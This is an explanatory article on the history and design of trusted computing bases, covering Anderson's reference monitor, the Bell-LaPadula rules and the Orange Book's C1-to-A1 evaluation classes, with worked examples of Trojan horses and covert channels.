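# Trusted computing bases and the Orange Book: how secure systems isolate the parts they must trust

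## What problem led to the idea of a small trusted core?

A trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a computer system's security policy to hold. The policy is the set of rules for who or what may do what to which data. Only a fault inside the base can let someone break those rules. Designers therefore try to keep the base small and separate from the rest of the system, so that people can examine all of it. The idea grew out of work for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. It became a standard part of computer security through the Orange Book, the criteria the US Department of Defense used to grade commercial systems in the 1980s.

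### From locked rooms to shared machines

For the first users of computers, security mostly meant controlling who entered the room. Schafer's *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question* describes expensive machines behind locked doors, with trained staff who ran jobs that users handed in on punched cards or tape. *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Ware, 1970) calls this traditional principle isolation, which meant putting the entire system in a place that outsiders could hardly enter. When a computer ran one job at a time, its operators could also easily protect data by removing one job's data before they loaded the next. Even so, in the early 1960s Earl Boebert, then at Stanford, exploited a flaw that let him read and change the machine's memory.

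Time-sharing undid this. A time-shared computer serves many people at once through terminals, some far away, and switches its processor among their programs so fast that each person rarely notices the others. Several users' programs and data sit in the same memory. The operating system, the software that schedules work and allocates the machine's resources, keeps them apart.

The Department of Defense set up a task force on the problem in 1967, under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation. Its report, which stayed classified until 1975, covered everything from wiretaps to printer ribbons, but two of its points bear directly on what followed. One was that an attacker may be a legitimate user who goes after files he has no authority to see. The other was that operating systems had grown so large that nobody could test them under every possible set of conditions. In a covering memorandum to the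 Defense Science Board, the task force concluded that existing technology could give acceptable security in a closed environment, where cleared users worked at guarded terminals over protected lines. It could not do so in an open one, with uncleared users on unprotected lines. (A clearance is the government's formal finding, after an investigation, that a person may see information up to a certain level.)

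The Air Force wanted the open kind. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* gives two cases. The Military Airlift Command ran a largely unclassified cargo and passenger service, but occasionally had to classify a mission that used the same aircraft and crews. It wanted to process information about those missions on its new mainframes while people with no clearance kept using them. The Air Force Data Services Center at the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to develop models on the same system where analysts would apply those models to Top Secret data.

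### The malicious user

Roger Schell, an Air Force major with a recent doctorate from MIT, was in charge of the service's research on these requirements, and his commanding officer pressed him to get expert support for it. This led to a panel, including Lipner, that met six times in 1972. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions and the cost of the existing workarounds. Some sites bought separate computers for separate kinds of work. Others ran classified jobs at night with the terminals disconnected, or cleared every user to the level of the most sensitive file on the machine. Anderson estimated that such practices added around 40 percent to the cost of an average system, or about $100 million a year on an annual bill of $347 million. The classified data that prompted these measures could be a very small part of the total. Two commands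 put it at under one percent, according to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972).

The panel feared what it called the malicious user, who has a legitimate account and uses it to reach data he has no right to see. Guards and encrypted lines keep outsiders away from a system, but they do not stop someone who is already working on it. Clearing everybody to the highest level removes this threat only by definition, and it defeats the purpose of sharing the machine. The danger grows with the user's freedom to program. A clerk who can only send queries to a database may still exploit a weakness in the query software, but he has fewer tools for an attack than a user who can write and run any program.

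Time-sharing systems had to protect users from one another's faulty programs, but Anderson argued that their designers had assumed a benign environment, in which any violation would be an accident. Such protection can work well for years and still fail against a person who deliberately looks for a case the designers overlooked.

### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

To state what a system should prevent, Anderson used a vocabulary that is still current. A subject is an active entity, such as a running program. An object is something that a subject acts on, such as a file, a device or another program. An access matrix has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the kinds of access that the subject has to the object. Here is a small one for an invented airlift office:

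| Subject | Cargo file | Mission file | Formatting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program running for the major | read, write | read, write | execute |
| Program running for the clerk | read, write | none | read, write, execute |

If the clerk's program tries to read the mission file, the system looks along the clerk's row to the mission column, finds no permission there, and refuses. If the major's program tries to write to the cargo file, the system finds "write" in the major's cell for that file and allows the operation.

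Suppose the clerk wrote the formatting program and hid a few extra lines in it. When the major runs it to tidy up a document, the program has all the major's permissions, and the hidden lines copy the mission file into the cargo file. The clerk reads the cargo file the next morning. The system checked every step against the matrix and each one was permitted, but the clerk still learned what was in the mission file. A program like this, which does something useful while secretly leaking data, is called a Trojan horse.

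*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981) traced the difficulty to a difference between computers and paper. A program can compromise a document without its user's help, because someone else usually wrote the program, whereas a pencil does only what the person holding it makes it do. The matrix has a further weakness when users control its contents. Under discretionary access control, the owner of a file decides who may read it, but anyone who can read it can usually copy it and pass the copy on. It is also hard to predict how such a matrix will change. Landwehr cites Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, who studied a system with six rules for changing the matrix and proved that no general procedure can determine whether a given permission could ever appear in a given cell.

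### The military rules

The alternative is mandatory access control, in which the system applies fixed rules to labels and users cannot override them. The armed forces already had such labels. A security level has two parts: a rank (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a set of categories, such as NUCLEAR, for subjects that require a separate clearance. The set may be empty. One level dominates another if its rank is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. In symbols:

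(a, C) dominates (b, D) if and only if a ≥ b and C ⊇ D

So (Top Secret, {NUCLEAR}) dominates (Secret, {NUCLEAR}). But neither (Secret, {NUCLEAR}) nor (Top Secret, no categories) dominates the other, because the first has a lower rank and the second lacks the NUCLEAR category. A person cleared for one of these two levels may not see material at the other.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the Air Force, began to turn this scheme into mathematics in Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*. Their model comes down to two rules:

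- **Read rule:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's level.
- **Write rule:** a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's level.

People often shorten these rules to "no read up" and "no write down". The first matches how people handle paper documents. The second is meant to defeat the Trojan horse, though it looks odd because it stops a Secret-cleared officer's program from writing to an unclassified file. Suppose the mission file is Secret, the cargo file is Unclassified, and the major is working at Secret. The clerk's formatting program can still read the mission file, because it runs at the major's level. When it tries to copy the text into the cargo file, the system blocks it, because Unclassified does not dominate Secret. The program's hidden lines can put the text only where a reader needs at least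 a Secret clearance.

If a program reads object A and writes to object B, the read rule requires the program's level to dominate A's, and the write rule requires B's level to dominate the program's. B's level therefore dominates A's. This means reads and writes can move information only to an equal or higher level, whatever the program's code contains.

This would leave the major unable to edit the cargo file at all, and the full model has a way round that. Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated it in modern notation with two levels for each subject. The clearance is fixed. The current level is the one at which the subject is working at the moment, and the clearance must dominate it. A major who wants to edit the cargo file works at Unclassified, and then no program that he runs can open the mission file. (Bell and LaPadula themselves used "write" for access that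 both reads and alters, which under their rules requires the two levels to be equal, and "append" for altering alone.)

ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the late 1960s used at several Pentagon sites, compared security levels before it let a job open a file. It also gave every new file the highest level that the job had accessed. But it had no write rule for existing files, so, as Landwehr pointed out, a Trojan horse could copy classified text into an existing unclassified file.

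The two rules protect only secrecy. They allow an uncleared program to write to a Secret file, so it could damage the file without reading it. Later models dealt with unauthorised changes separately.

### Anderson's reference monitor

In Bell and LaPadula's model, a system is secure if every state it can reach obeys both rules. To prove that a system is secure, one shows that its starting state obeys the rules and that no operation that changes permissions or levels can lead from a state that obeys them to one that doesn't. Rushby noticed that the model rests on an unstated assumption that the machine actually enforces the recorded permissions. If a program can reach memory by bypassing those permissions, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't show that the machine is secure.

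Anderson had described the missing part the year before Bell and LaPadula's first report. A reference monitor is the abstract idea of a mechanism that checks every access by a subject to an object against a list of what that subject may do. He took the idea from work on protection by Butler Lampson and by Graham and Denning. The hardware and software that put it into practice he called the reference validation mechanism, and he used "security kernel" for the software portion. He set three requirements, each with a reason:

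1. The mechanism must be tamper-proof. Anderson thought this one obvious, because if a program can alter the mechanism, its checks are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. If the system suspends the checks for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to complete analysis.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. The mechanism is the system's security, so there has to be a way to find out that it works correctly in all cases. Without one there is no basis for certifying the system.

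Exempting a program from the checks that the second requirement calls for weakens the system at that point and also adds the program to what somebody has to examine. Exempting a few large programs can make the third requirement impossible to meet.

Schell, Downey and Popek (1973), in *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems*, listed the same three principles, calling them complete mediation, isolation and simplicity. They also expected that if security depended only on the kernel, engineers could change the rest of the operating system without certifying it again. Neither they nor Anderson gave a figure for "small enough". In 1981 Landwehr reported that it had been difficult to isolate all the security functions of a general-purpose system without creating a fairly large and fairly slow kernel.

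### The case against GCOS III

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial product, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined a user's program to its own area of memory and so served as a limited kind of reference monitor.

A program confined in this way must call the operating system to read from a disk or print a line, and the operating system then acts on the program's behalf. Most of GCOS III ran in supervisor state, a privileged mode in which the hardware suspended the bounds check. A user who could trick an operating system service into fetching the wrong data could therefore bypass the register without changing it, which violated the second requirement.

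Even if GCOS III is counted as part of the mechanism because it did the rest of the checking, the mechanism fails the third requirement. Anderson put GCOS III and its supporting software at between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for complete analysis. On the first requirement, he said only that several penetration exercises against the system had succeeded.

The hardware was as much at fault as the programming. Most machines of the time had just two modes, one with checks and one without. A routine that only needed to copy a result into the caller's memory had to run in the unchecked mode, which could reach everything. In most systems the routine could not identify the program that had called it, so it could not check whether the request was proper. Large operating systems therefore ran entirely with full privileges, and a mistake anywhere in them might be a security hole.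 Anderson wrote that similar criticism applied to every other commercial system. He had more hope for machines such as Honeywell's Multics computer, whose hardware could check each reference to a program or a block of data, including references by most of the operating system.

### Why failed attacks prove nothing

The usual way to judge a system's security was to hire experts, called "tiger teams," to try to break in. Anderson noted that no tiger team was known to have failed, but he argued that a failure would not show the system was secure, because the result depends on the team's skill and experience. If a team found nothing, he wrote, the system's security would simply be unknown. Schell and colleagues argued that finding and fixing flaws hardly hinders an attacker as long as one remains that he can find and use.

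Anderson cited one large system as evidence. After a team broke into it, its owners and the manufacturer made more than 250 changes to the operating system, which took 10 to 15 man-years of work over six months. A second team then broke in with less than one man-week of effort.

He also estimated what an attack would cost. Breaking into an ordinary system would take under $3,000, and breaking into one whose known flaws had all been repaired would take about $8,000. For a system redesigned around a security model, he wrote only "blocked". He based the two dollar figures on real exercises, but "blocked" was a forecast, made before anyone had built such a system and in a document requesting Air Force funding for one.

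### What the monitor leaves out

Anderson was explicit about the limits of the concept. A reference monitor controls what the major's program may do, but it cannot establish that the person at the terminal is the major. The system needs separate authentication to establish who a user is, physical protection for the machine, its terminals and its tapes, and security for the lines between them. The programs used to build the system need attention too, since a compiler might insert a trap door, a hidden way past the checks.

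The concept also assumes that the hardware works. Anderson conceded that nobody could guarantee this, but he reported that hardware faults had affected security on large shared systems in only a few isolated incidents. Ware had been more concerned, warning that any hardware failure, such as an error in a single bit of memory, might affect the security controls.

### Trusted and trustworthy

All of these things, from the password check to the memory chips, are trusted in the technical sense that their failure can break the security policy. A part is trustworthy if there is good reason to believe it will not fail. The blog Financial Cryptography repeats a definition that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a contact in the intelligence world: a trusted system is one that can break your security. GCOS III was thoroughly trusted by that standard, because most of its instructions ran with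 the power to read any user's data, but nobody had good reason to think it trustworthy.

Anderson's second requirement determines which parts of a system are trusted, and his third is meant to let someone check whether they deserve that trust. The same distinction applies to an exception in Bell and LaPadula's model, which exempts certain "trusted subjects" from the write rule on the assumption that they will put information only in files with the right labels. The exemption lets such a program move secrets into files with lower classifications. The model cannot establish whether the program uses this ability properly, so somebody has to examine it.

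## What belongs inside the trusted computing base?

In 1972, Anderson described a reference monitor and the security kernel that implements it. If a kernel enforced the rules on every other program, nobody would need to examine those other programs. Engineers who built kernels found this was not quite possible. MITRE's demonstration kernel for the PDP-11/45 minicomputer had only about 20 subroutines and 1,000 instructions, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997). But while applying Bell and LaPadula's model to it, MITRE's researchers concluded that a practical system needs some programs outside the kernel that are allowed to break the model's write rule. "Trusted computing base" came to mean the kernel together with such programs, and later a good deal more.

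### The print spooler

A print spooler is a program that holds documents in a queue until the printer is free. When someone prints a document, the system saves a copy, called a spool file. The spooler reads the spool file, sends it to the printer and then deletes it. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) used the spooler to show how the military rules get in the way of ordinary work.

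Suppose the clerk prints an Unclassified cargo list and someone else prints a Top Secret plan. Under the read rule, the spooler can read both spool files only if it runs at Top Secret. The designer must then choose a level for the files.

If every spool file is Top Secret, the spooler can read and delete them all, but the clerk can no longer open his own spool file to check on his job. For this reason designers usually give each spool file the level of its owner. The clerk can then check on his job, and the spooler can still read the file, because Top Secret dominates Unclassified. But the spooler cannot delete the file when the job has finished. Deleting a file alters it, which counts as writing, and the write rule forbids a Top Secret program to write to an Unclassified file. Used spool files would therefore pile up on the disk.

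The rule is useful even here. Any Unclassified program can see whether an Unclassified file still exists, so a spooler with hidden code could leak a secret one bit at a time by deleting some files immediately and leaving others for a minute.

MacKenzie and Pottinger mention that a designer could build completely separate printing paths for each security level. Otherwise, the system has to exempt the spooler from the write rule. That makes the spooler a trusted process, a program outside the kernel that is allowed to break the kernel's rules. The kernel won't stop it from copying Top Secret text into an Unclassified file, so enforcing the policy depends on the spooler's own code.

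The requirements for that code are also hard to state in terms of the two rules. Rushby listed some of them: the spooler must print the correct classification on each job's header page, keep parts of one job out of another, and never feed one user's input back to a different user, and no other program may take over the spooler's privileges. In KSOS, a secure Unix-compatible system that Ford Aerospace was building for the Department of Defense, the trusted processes also included backup programs and parts of the network interface.

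### Competing definitions

Grace Nibaldi of MITRE used the term "trusted computing base" in print in October 1979, two years before the paper by Rushby, whom writers often credit with the term. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979) described how to arrive at a trusted computing base by identifying every function of the system that has to do with protection, separating those functions from the rest, and isolating them so that nothing can tamper with them. Her definition included hardware and firmware (software built into the hardware) as well as ordinary programs.

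Five weeks later, Nibaldi (1979) defined the base in *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system". It had to provide a basic protection environment, equivalent to a security kernel, and additional services like those that trusted processes supply. Rushby used the term in much the same sense, for the combination of kernel and trusted processes. It is unclear who coined the term.

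The glossary of the Orange Book, a Department of Defense (1985) standard, widened the definition of a trusted computing base from "access control mechanisms" to all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. It added that enforcement also depends on what administrators enter. If an officer mistakenly records a clerk's clearance as Secret, even a correct base will show the clerk Secret files.

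*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson et al., 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small part of the hardware and software that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger part that can misbehave without harming security.

The glossary and Nibaldi's November report define the base by what its parts are for, whereas Lampson and colleagues define it by what happens if a part misbehaves. The two definitions usually agree, but some components, such as the scheduler that decides whose program runs next, have no protective purpose and can still break the policy. Schaefer recalls that schedulers needed information about the whole system to work efficiently, including programs at every security level. Even if a scheduler controls no access to files, the way it allots time to an Unclassified program could leak information about a Secret one. If the policy forbids such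 leaks, the scheduler is inside the base.

Whether device drivers, the programs that operate disks and other equipment, belong inside the trusted computing base depends on the hardware. Walker's *The advent of trusted computer operating systems* compares two machines from around 1980. On the PDP-11, input and output went directly to memory without the usual checks, so a faulty or malicious driver could reach anybody's data, and every driver had to be in the kernel. Honeywell's Level 6 computer, with an optional protection module, checked those transfers like any other use of memory, so its drivers could stay outside the kernel.

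### Why the term does not mean "small"

Section 6.3 of the Orange Book explains why it uses the term "trusted computing base". The Department of Defense wanted manufacturers to offer trusted systems widely, and it wanted to grade products both with and without a security kernel. Some products without a kernel were too large or complex to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to analyze completely. The term covers all these products because it can refer to a kernel, a filter that screens data on its way in or out, or "the entire trusted computer system". According to the section, the base in a general-purpose machine may include the whole operating system.

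Schaefer, who helped write the criteria, remembers other motives too. Many researchers thought a kernel that checked every access would be too slow, and programs such as schedulers did not fit the idea of a kernel that followed the rules it enforced. He considers the new term vague and says adopting it meant abandoning the third requirement.

That seems too strong for the standard itself. Section 6.3 calls for a base as simple as its functions permit, and states that confidence becomes harder to justify as the amount of code grows. The next section revises the third requirement to say that the base must have a "sufficiently simple organization and complexity" for complete analysis and tests. Schaefer himself defends the change from "small enough", because the older wording assumed that small programs are simple. Some companies had limited the length of each module, so their programmers split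 long routines into short pieces that called one another, which made the code as a whole harder to follow.

Calling something a kernel did not keep it small. Rushby (1984) complained in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* that security kernels tended to be "rather large, complex, and unstructured".

Every system that enforces a policy has a trusted computing base, even if no one planned it. GCOS III had one with a few hundred thousand instructions. A trusted base is small only if its designers make it small. Nibaldi said that to do this, they should leave out every operation that security does not strictly need and let the hardware do as much of the protecting as it can. She conceded that designers might include other code to make the system faster, but she discouraged it. Code that runs with the kernel's full privileges belongs to the base whatever its purpose, because it can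 subvert the kernel's checks.

### How the policy moves the boundary

The same program can be inside the base for one policy and outside it for another. Rushby gave the example of the ACCAT Guard, a military system that passed messages between a highly classified computer and a less classified one. Messages to the more classified computer could pass freely, but an officer had to review each message going the other way and decide whether to release it.

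The Guard's builders used the KSOS kernel, whose main rule was that information could flow only upward. Every downward message therefore had to go through trusted processes that existed only to bypass that rule. Landwehr reported that verifying those processes took far more resources than planned, and Rushby doubted that the kernel had contributed much to the Guard's security.

Rushby and Nibaldi disagreed about whether it helps to split the base into a kernel and trusted processes. Nibaldi wrote in her November report that designers keep trusted processes out of the kernel to make both easier to verify. Rushby replied, in effect, that neither could be verified without the other, and that nobody had a theory of how properties proved of each would combine to make the whole secure. He proposed a kernel that would enforce no policy of its own and only keep components apart. The Guard supports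 his complaint about kernels that enforce a single policy everywhere, but one troubled project cannot show that the split never helps.

A policy can also be so demanding that the whole system falls inside the trusted computing base. Nibaldi pointed out that a general guarantee that authorised users will always get the service they are entitled to would require the entire system, including application programs, to work correctly at all times. She suggested settling for narrower guarantees that an operating system can enforce, such as a quota that stops one user from filling up everyone's storage.

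The Orange Book says in section 6.3 that some systems have policies about things that only the application distinguishes. In those systems, part of the application belongs in the trusted computing base.

Suppose a shop's staff share a computer with its web server, the program that answers requests from customers' browsers. Each employee has an account. The web server and the orders database run under their own accounts, with no special privileges and no access to staff files.

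One policy is that users of the machine cannot read each other's files. The operating system enforces it by checking which account made each request to open a file. If an attacker took complete control of the web server, the operating system would still deny its requests to open a user's files. The web server is therefore outside the trusted computing base for this policy.

Another policy is that customers see only their own orders. The operating system cannot enforce it, because every customer's request arrives through the same account, and the database gives the web server any order it requests. Only the web server's code matches customers to their orders, so under this policy the web server is inside the base. If that code shows order 1042 to anyone who types the number into the address bar, it breaks the policy even though the operating system and the database have worked as designed.

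Alice's text editor, by contrast, has no access to the orders, but it runs with all her permissions. If it were a Trojan horse, it could copy her private files into a folder that her colleague Bob can read.

| Component | Users cannot read each other's files | Customers see only their own orders |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | inside | inside |
| Web server | outside | inside |
| Database software | outside | inside |
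| Alice's text editor | inside | outside |

Neither base contains the other. The designer can also change what each base includes. If Alice's and Bob's files carried labels in separate categories and the system enforced the read and write rules, the editor could not put Alice's text anywhere that Bob could read it, so the editor would no longer be part of the base for the first policy.

### Assume the component is hostile

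An analyst fills in such a table by assuming, for each component, that an attacker wrote it and that everything else works correctly. If the policy can then be broken, the component is inside the base.

Testing components one at a time can miss a combination that breaks security. Suppose two filters in a row check outgoing mail for secret material. If only one is hostile, the other still blocks the leak, so each appears to be outside the base. If both are hostile, the secret gets out. It is safer to draw the proposed boundary first and then assume that everything outside it is hostile at the same time. Schaefer remembers kernel researchers saying, almost as a mantra, that if the good guys write the code inside the perimeter, the system is secure even if the adversary writes the rest.

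The shop could use this test to check whether a redesign shrinks its base. Suppose a small login program starts a separate process for each customer, and the database gives that process only that customer's orders. The operating system lets the process communicate only with the database and that customer's browser. The large body of code that builds the web pages runs inside these processes. If that code is hostile, it can still put a script in the page that makes the customer's browser send the orders to an accomplice, who is also a customer. The page-building code therefore remains inside the base unless the shop blocks that route too.

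## How did the Orange Book grade systems?

The Orange Book, named for the color of its cover, is the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. A new government center issued it in August 1983, and the Defense Department made it a standard in December 1985. The book sorted computer systems into seven classes: D at the bottom, then C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3, and A1 at the top. A system's class depended both on what its trusted computing base did and on the evidence that the base did it correctly.

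### Drafts and authors

For most of the 1970s, the department paid contractors to build secure systems. Lipner describes how Walker, then on the staff of the Secretary of Defense, changed the strategy late in the decade so that manufacturers would build security into the products they sold to everyone and the government would evaluate the results. This required published criteria. Nibaldi proposed seven levels in her October 1979 report. In 1981 the department set up a Computer Security Center at the National Security Agency, with Schell as its deputy director. The center evaluated products for free and published their ratings in an Evaluated Products List for purchasing officers.

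The first public draft came out in May 1982 in a powder-blue cover. Schaefer, then the center's chief scientist, recalls that the authors hoped to finish by October but received enough comments to fill several file drawers. Developers lobbied for wording that would give their products the best rating. Buyers wanted to copy the requirements for a single class straight into a contract, so the authors repeated the full list under every class. White and olive-green drafts followed before the orange edition.

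Sheila Brand directed the work and was the primary author. The book credits six other people as its original architects: Grace Hammonds (formerly Nibaldi) and Peter Tasker of MITRE, Daniel Edwards, Schell and Schaefer of the center, and Theodore Lee of the computer maker Sperry.

Turning the book into a department-wide standard took two more years. Some agencies feared that it would stifle research. One wanted an extra class, C3, to suit its own policy, and others wanted the standard to be optional because nobody had validated a threat to computer security. During these talks, the center's managers did not let the authors revise the text to reflect what they were learning from evaluations, because changes might reopen settled questions. Schaefer remembers having to defend criteria he knew to be flawed.

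### Purposes and requirements

The Orange Book had three stated purposes: to show manufacturers what security features to build into new products, to give the Defense Department a measure of how far it could trust a system with sensitive data, and to give buyers requirements to put into their specifications.

The center rated each product without regard to where it would run, so a good rating did not give anyone permission to use the product for classified work. Officials responsible for a site still had to consider its users, buildings and procedures before they approved the system.

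The classes grew out of six fundamental requirements:

1. **Security policy:** the system enforces explicit rules about access, both mandatory and discretionary.
2. **Marking:** every object carries a label that the rules can refer to.
3. **Identification:** the system knows which person each subject is acting for.
4. **Accountability:** the system keeps a protected log, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever was responsible.
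5. **Assurance:** independent evaluators can examine the mechanisms behind the four requirements above and judge whether they work.
6. **Continuous protection:** nobody can tamper with those mechanisms at any time in the system's life.

The policy, marking, identification and accountability requirements concern features, or what a system does, while assurance and continuous protection concern the reasons for believing it does those things.

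Features and assurance can vary independently. Suppose two systems both refuse to let the clerk's program read the major's mission file. Both were tested for a month, but the makers of the second also wrote a mathematical model of the policy, showed that the design agrees with it, and compared the design with the code. The clerk sees the same refusal on both, but there is better reason to think that the second will refuse in cases nobody has tried.

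The book divides assurance into two kinds. Operational assurance comes from the structure of the running system, such as hardware that keeps user programs out of the trusted base. Life-cycle assurance comes from how people design, test and change the system.

### The seven classes

Each class above D includes nearly everything the class below it requires. The table lists the main additions and the systems the 1982 draft named as likely candidates.

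| Class | Main new features | Main new evidence | Candidates in the 1982 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: Minimal Protection | none | none | none |
| C1: Discretionary Security Protection | users log in and control who may use their files | tests find no obvious way around the controls | Unix |
| C2: Controlled Access Protection | access control down to a single user, an audit log, no leftover data in reused storage | tests also look for obvious flaws that expose the log or passwords | security add-ons for IBM's MVS |
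| B1: Labeled Security Protection | labels and mandatory access control | a model of the policy, analysis of the code | Honeywell's GCOS with added security |
| B2: Structured Protection | mandatory control over all resources, a trusted path for login | a formal model, a modular base, a search for indirect leaks | Multics |
| B3: Security Domains | lists of people denied access, security alarms, safe recovery after a crash | a simple base without inessential code | a planned redesign of Multics |
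| A1: Verified Design | none | a formal specification of the design, checked against the model | KVM/370, KSOS, SCOMP, SACDIN |

Class D was for systems that had been evaluated but failed to meet the requirements of any higher class. Later drafts omitted the list of candidates. Lipner points out that evaluators then had to interpret the requirements without real systems to compare them with.

C1 was meant for cooperating users whose data was all equally sensitive. Its controls mainly stopped people from reading or destroying each other's files by accident. C2 used the audit log to hold each user accountable for their actions. It also required that when a system gave a program disk space that had held somebody else's file, the program could not read the old contents.

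The clerk's Trojan horse could still succeed against a C2 system. B1 was the lowest class that required systems to stop it. The 1982 draft required labels at B1 but not the write rule. According to Lipner, the rule was restored so that programmers would not have to handle labels differently on B1 and B2 systems. People at the center called B1 "training wheels" because they expected manufacturers to start there and move up.

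### B2 and the structure of the base

Up to B1, a manufacturer could add security to an existing operating system and leave the rest mostly unchanged. The trusted base of such a system might include most of its code, and the Department of Defense conceded that evaluators could judge it mainly by testing, so the Orange Book kept these systems in the lower classes.

B2 required engineers to divide the base into well-defined, largely independent modules and to give each module only the privileges it needed. They also had to use the available hardware to separate the parts critical to protection from the rest. If one module decides who may open a file and another sorts file names alphabetically, a mistake in the second should not be able to change the first one's decisions.

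The developer also had to describe everything the base did at its boundary with other programs, including its error messages. This description, which the book calls a descriptive top-level specification, could be in ordinary English, and evaluators could test the base against it. The policy model, which could be informal at B1, had to be formal and proved consistent with its axioms.

At B2, mandatory rules expanded to cover every resource that programs outside the base could reach, including devices. The developer also had to search for covert channels, which pass information in ways the access rules do not cover, and estimate how much each could carry. At this level the search covered only storage channels, in which one program changes something another can observe, such as the amount of free disk space.

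B2 also required a trusted path for logging in, which is a direct connection to the base that no other program can imitate. One example is a special key that the hardware always passes to the base. Without one, the clerk could leave a terminal running a program that imitates the login screen and records the major's password.

B2 also introduced configuration management, a system for controlling changes to the trusted computing base. It had to keep the design documents, the source code and the running version consistent with one another. Developers needed a tool to compare each new version with the old one, to confirm that only the intended changes had been made.

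### B3 and the removal of inessential code

At B3, the trusted computing base had to meet all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. The Orange Book did not explicitly require a security kernel, but Schaefer says a B3 system was clearly intended to have one.

B3's main demand was that engineers put significant effort into "minimizing the complexity of the TCB" and excluding modules that were not critical to protection. A module that alphabetizes file names could stay in the base at B2 if the design kept it separate, but at B3 it should run outside the base as an ordinary program with the user's own permissions. Even if it misbehaves, it can then reach only what that user can, and evaluators no longer have to examine it as part of the base.

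What remained of the base had to use one complete, conceptually simple and precisely defined protection mechanism, which had to play a central part in keeping the base's parts separate. The book called for layering, in which each part relies only on simpler parts below it, and for data hiding, in which modules cannot access each other's internal data. Together these let a reader check one part without keeping the whole system in mind.

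Evaluators still had to use judgement, because the book set no limit on lines of code and did not define "significant" effort. Two evaluation teams could agree that a module was inessential but disagree about whether the product should lose its rating for including it.

B3 also required the base to watch for events that might indicate an attack and alert an administrator. The search for covert channels now included timing channels, where one program signals to another by changing how fast the system responds. After a crash, the system had to restart without losing its protection.

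B3 systems also had to let users list people who could not have access to a file. By Schaefer's account, the authors put this requirement at B3 because it did not fit the other classes. B1 was supposed to add little more than labels to C2, B2 already had to deal with covert channels and meet a much harder design standard, and A1 was to add only evidence. C2 had the audit log, which the authors thought was enough of a step from C1. The only alternative to B3 was to drop the requirement. The authors later regretted the choice, because nobody had worked out what should happen when a person's name was on both the list of people allowed and the list of people denied.

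### A1 and the five criteria for design

An A1 system did nothing that a B3 system did not do. The book describes the two as "functionally equivalent", with no new policy requirements and no new architectural features. The difference was the evidence for the design, which had to meet five criteria:

1. The developer writes a formal model of the security policy and proves that it is consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy.
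2. The developer writes a formal top-level specification, which defines in mathematical language what each function of the base does. It also covers the hardware mechanisms that keep programs apart.
3. The developer shows that this specification agrees with the model, by formal methods where tools exist and by informal argument elsewhere.
4. The developer shows informally that the actual hardware, firmware and software match the specification, element by element.
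5. The developer uses formal methods to analyze covert channels, although informal methods are acceptable for finding timing channels, and justifies any channel that remains.

Take a function that opens a file for reading. Let L(s) be the level of subject s and L(o) the level of object o. The model counts a state as secure for reading if L(s) dominates L(o) for every pair (s, o) in the table of current read accesses. The specification of the function might be:

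open_read(s, o): if L(s) dominates L(o), add (s, o) to the table; otherwise leave the table unchanged.

To show that this agrees with the model, the developer assumes that every pair in the table obeys the rule before the call. If the function refuses, the table doesn't change. If it succeeds, the table has one new pair, which obeys the rule because the function has just checked it. Either way, every pair obeys the rule after the call. The developer has to make this kind of argument for every function that could affect the rule, including any that changes a level.

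The fourth criterion then requires someone to find the source code that compares the two levels and explain how it corresponds to the condition in the specification. This explanation is not a proof, so the code could still contain a mistake even if the design is sound.

A1 also tightened the procedures for building and delivering the software. Developers had to protect the master copies of everything used to build the base, and customers needed a way to confirm that the software they received exactly matched the master copy. Otherwise, someone could replace the software in transit, and the evidence would describe a different program from the one the customer was running.

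Better evidence does not make a policy stronger, though newcomers sometimes assumed it did. Schaefer gives the example of an A1 system whose users all work at the same security level. The mandatory rules let any program copy data between files at that level, so a Trojan horse can still copy one user's file to a place where another user can read it. The structure of an A1 system protects against many attacks on the base itself, but this attack uses only operations that the policy permits.

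### The class that disappeared

The drafts had an eighth class, A2 (Verified Implementation), which would have required formal verification of the product down to its source code, by a method that a machine could check. The 1982 draft also called for formal analysis of the hardware and attention to tools such as compilers, which turn source code into the instructions a machine runs. According to Lipner, only people with security clearances could have worked on such a system.

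The draft described A2 as well beyond the state of the art and named no candidate for it. Schaefer says the authors removed it in 1983 because it made no sense to define a class nobody could reach, which they would have to redefine if the technology ever caught up. Nibaldi had gone further in 1979 by requiring, at her top level, analysis of the object code, the instructions a compiler produces.

The published book has a short section called "Beyond Class (A1)" that describes possible directions for research, including verification of source code, tests that a computer generates from the formal specification, and checks on compilers and hardware. It also reports that proofs about code had so far succeeded only when the most detailed specification closely matched the code.

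Schaefer recalls that even after the class was removed, at least one contract required an A2 product so that the system would not become obsolete.

### One requirement from C1 to A1

The requirement for security testing appears in every class from C1 up, and its wording shows how the demands grew.

At C1, testers had to confirm that the security mechanisms worked as documented and that there were "no obvious ways" to get around them. At C2, they also had to search for obvious flaws that would break the separation between users' resources or expose the audit log or passwords. A product with a subtle flaw could still qualify for either class.

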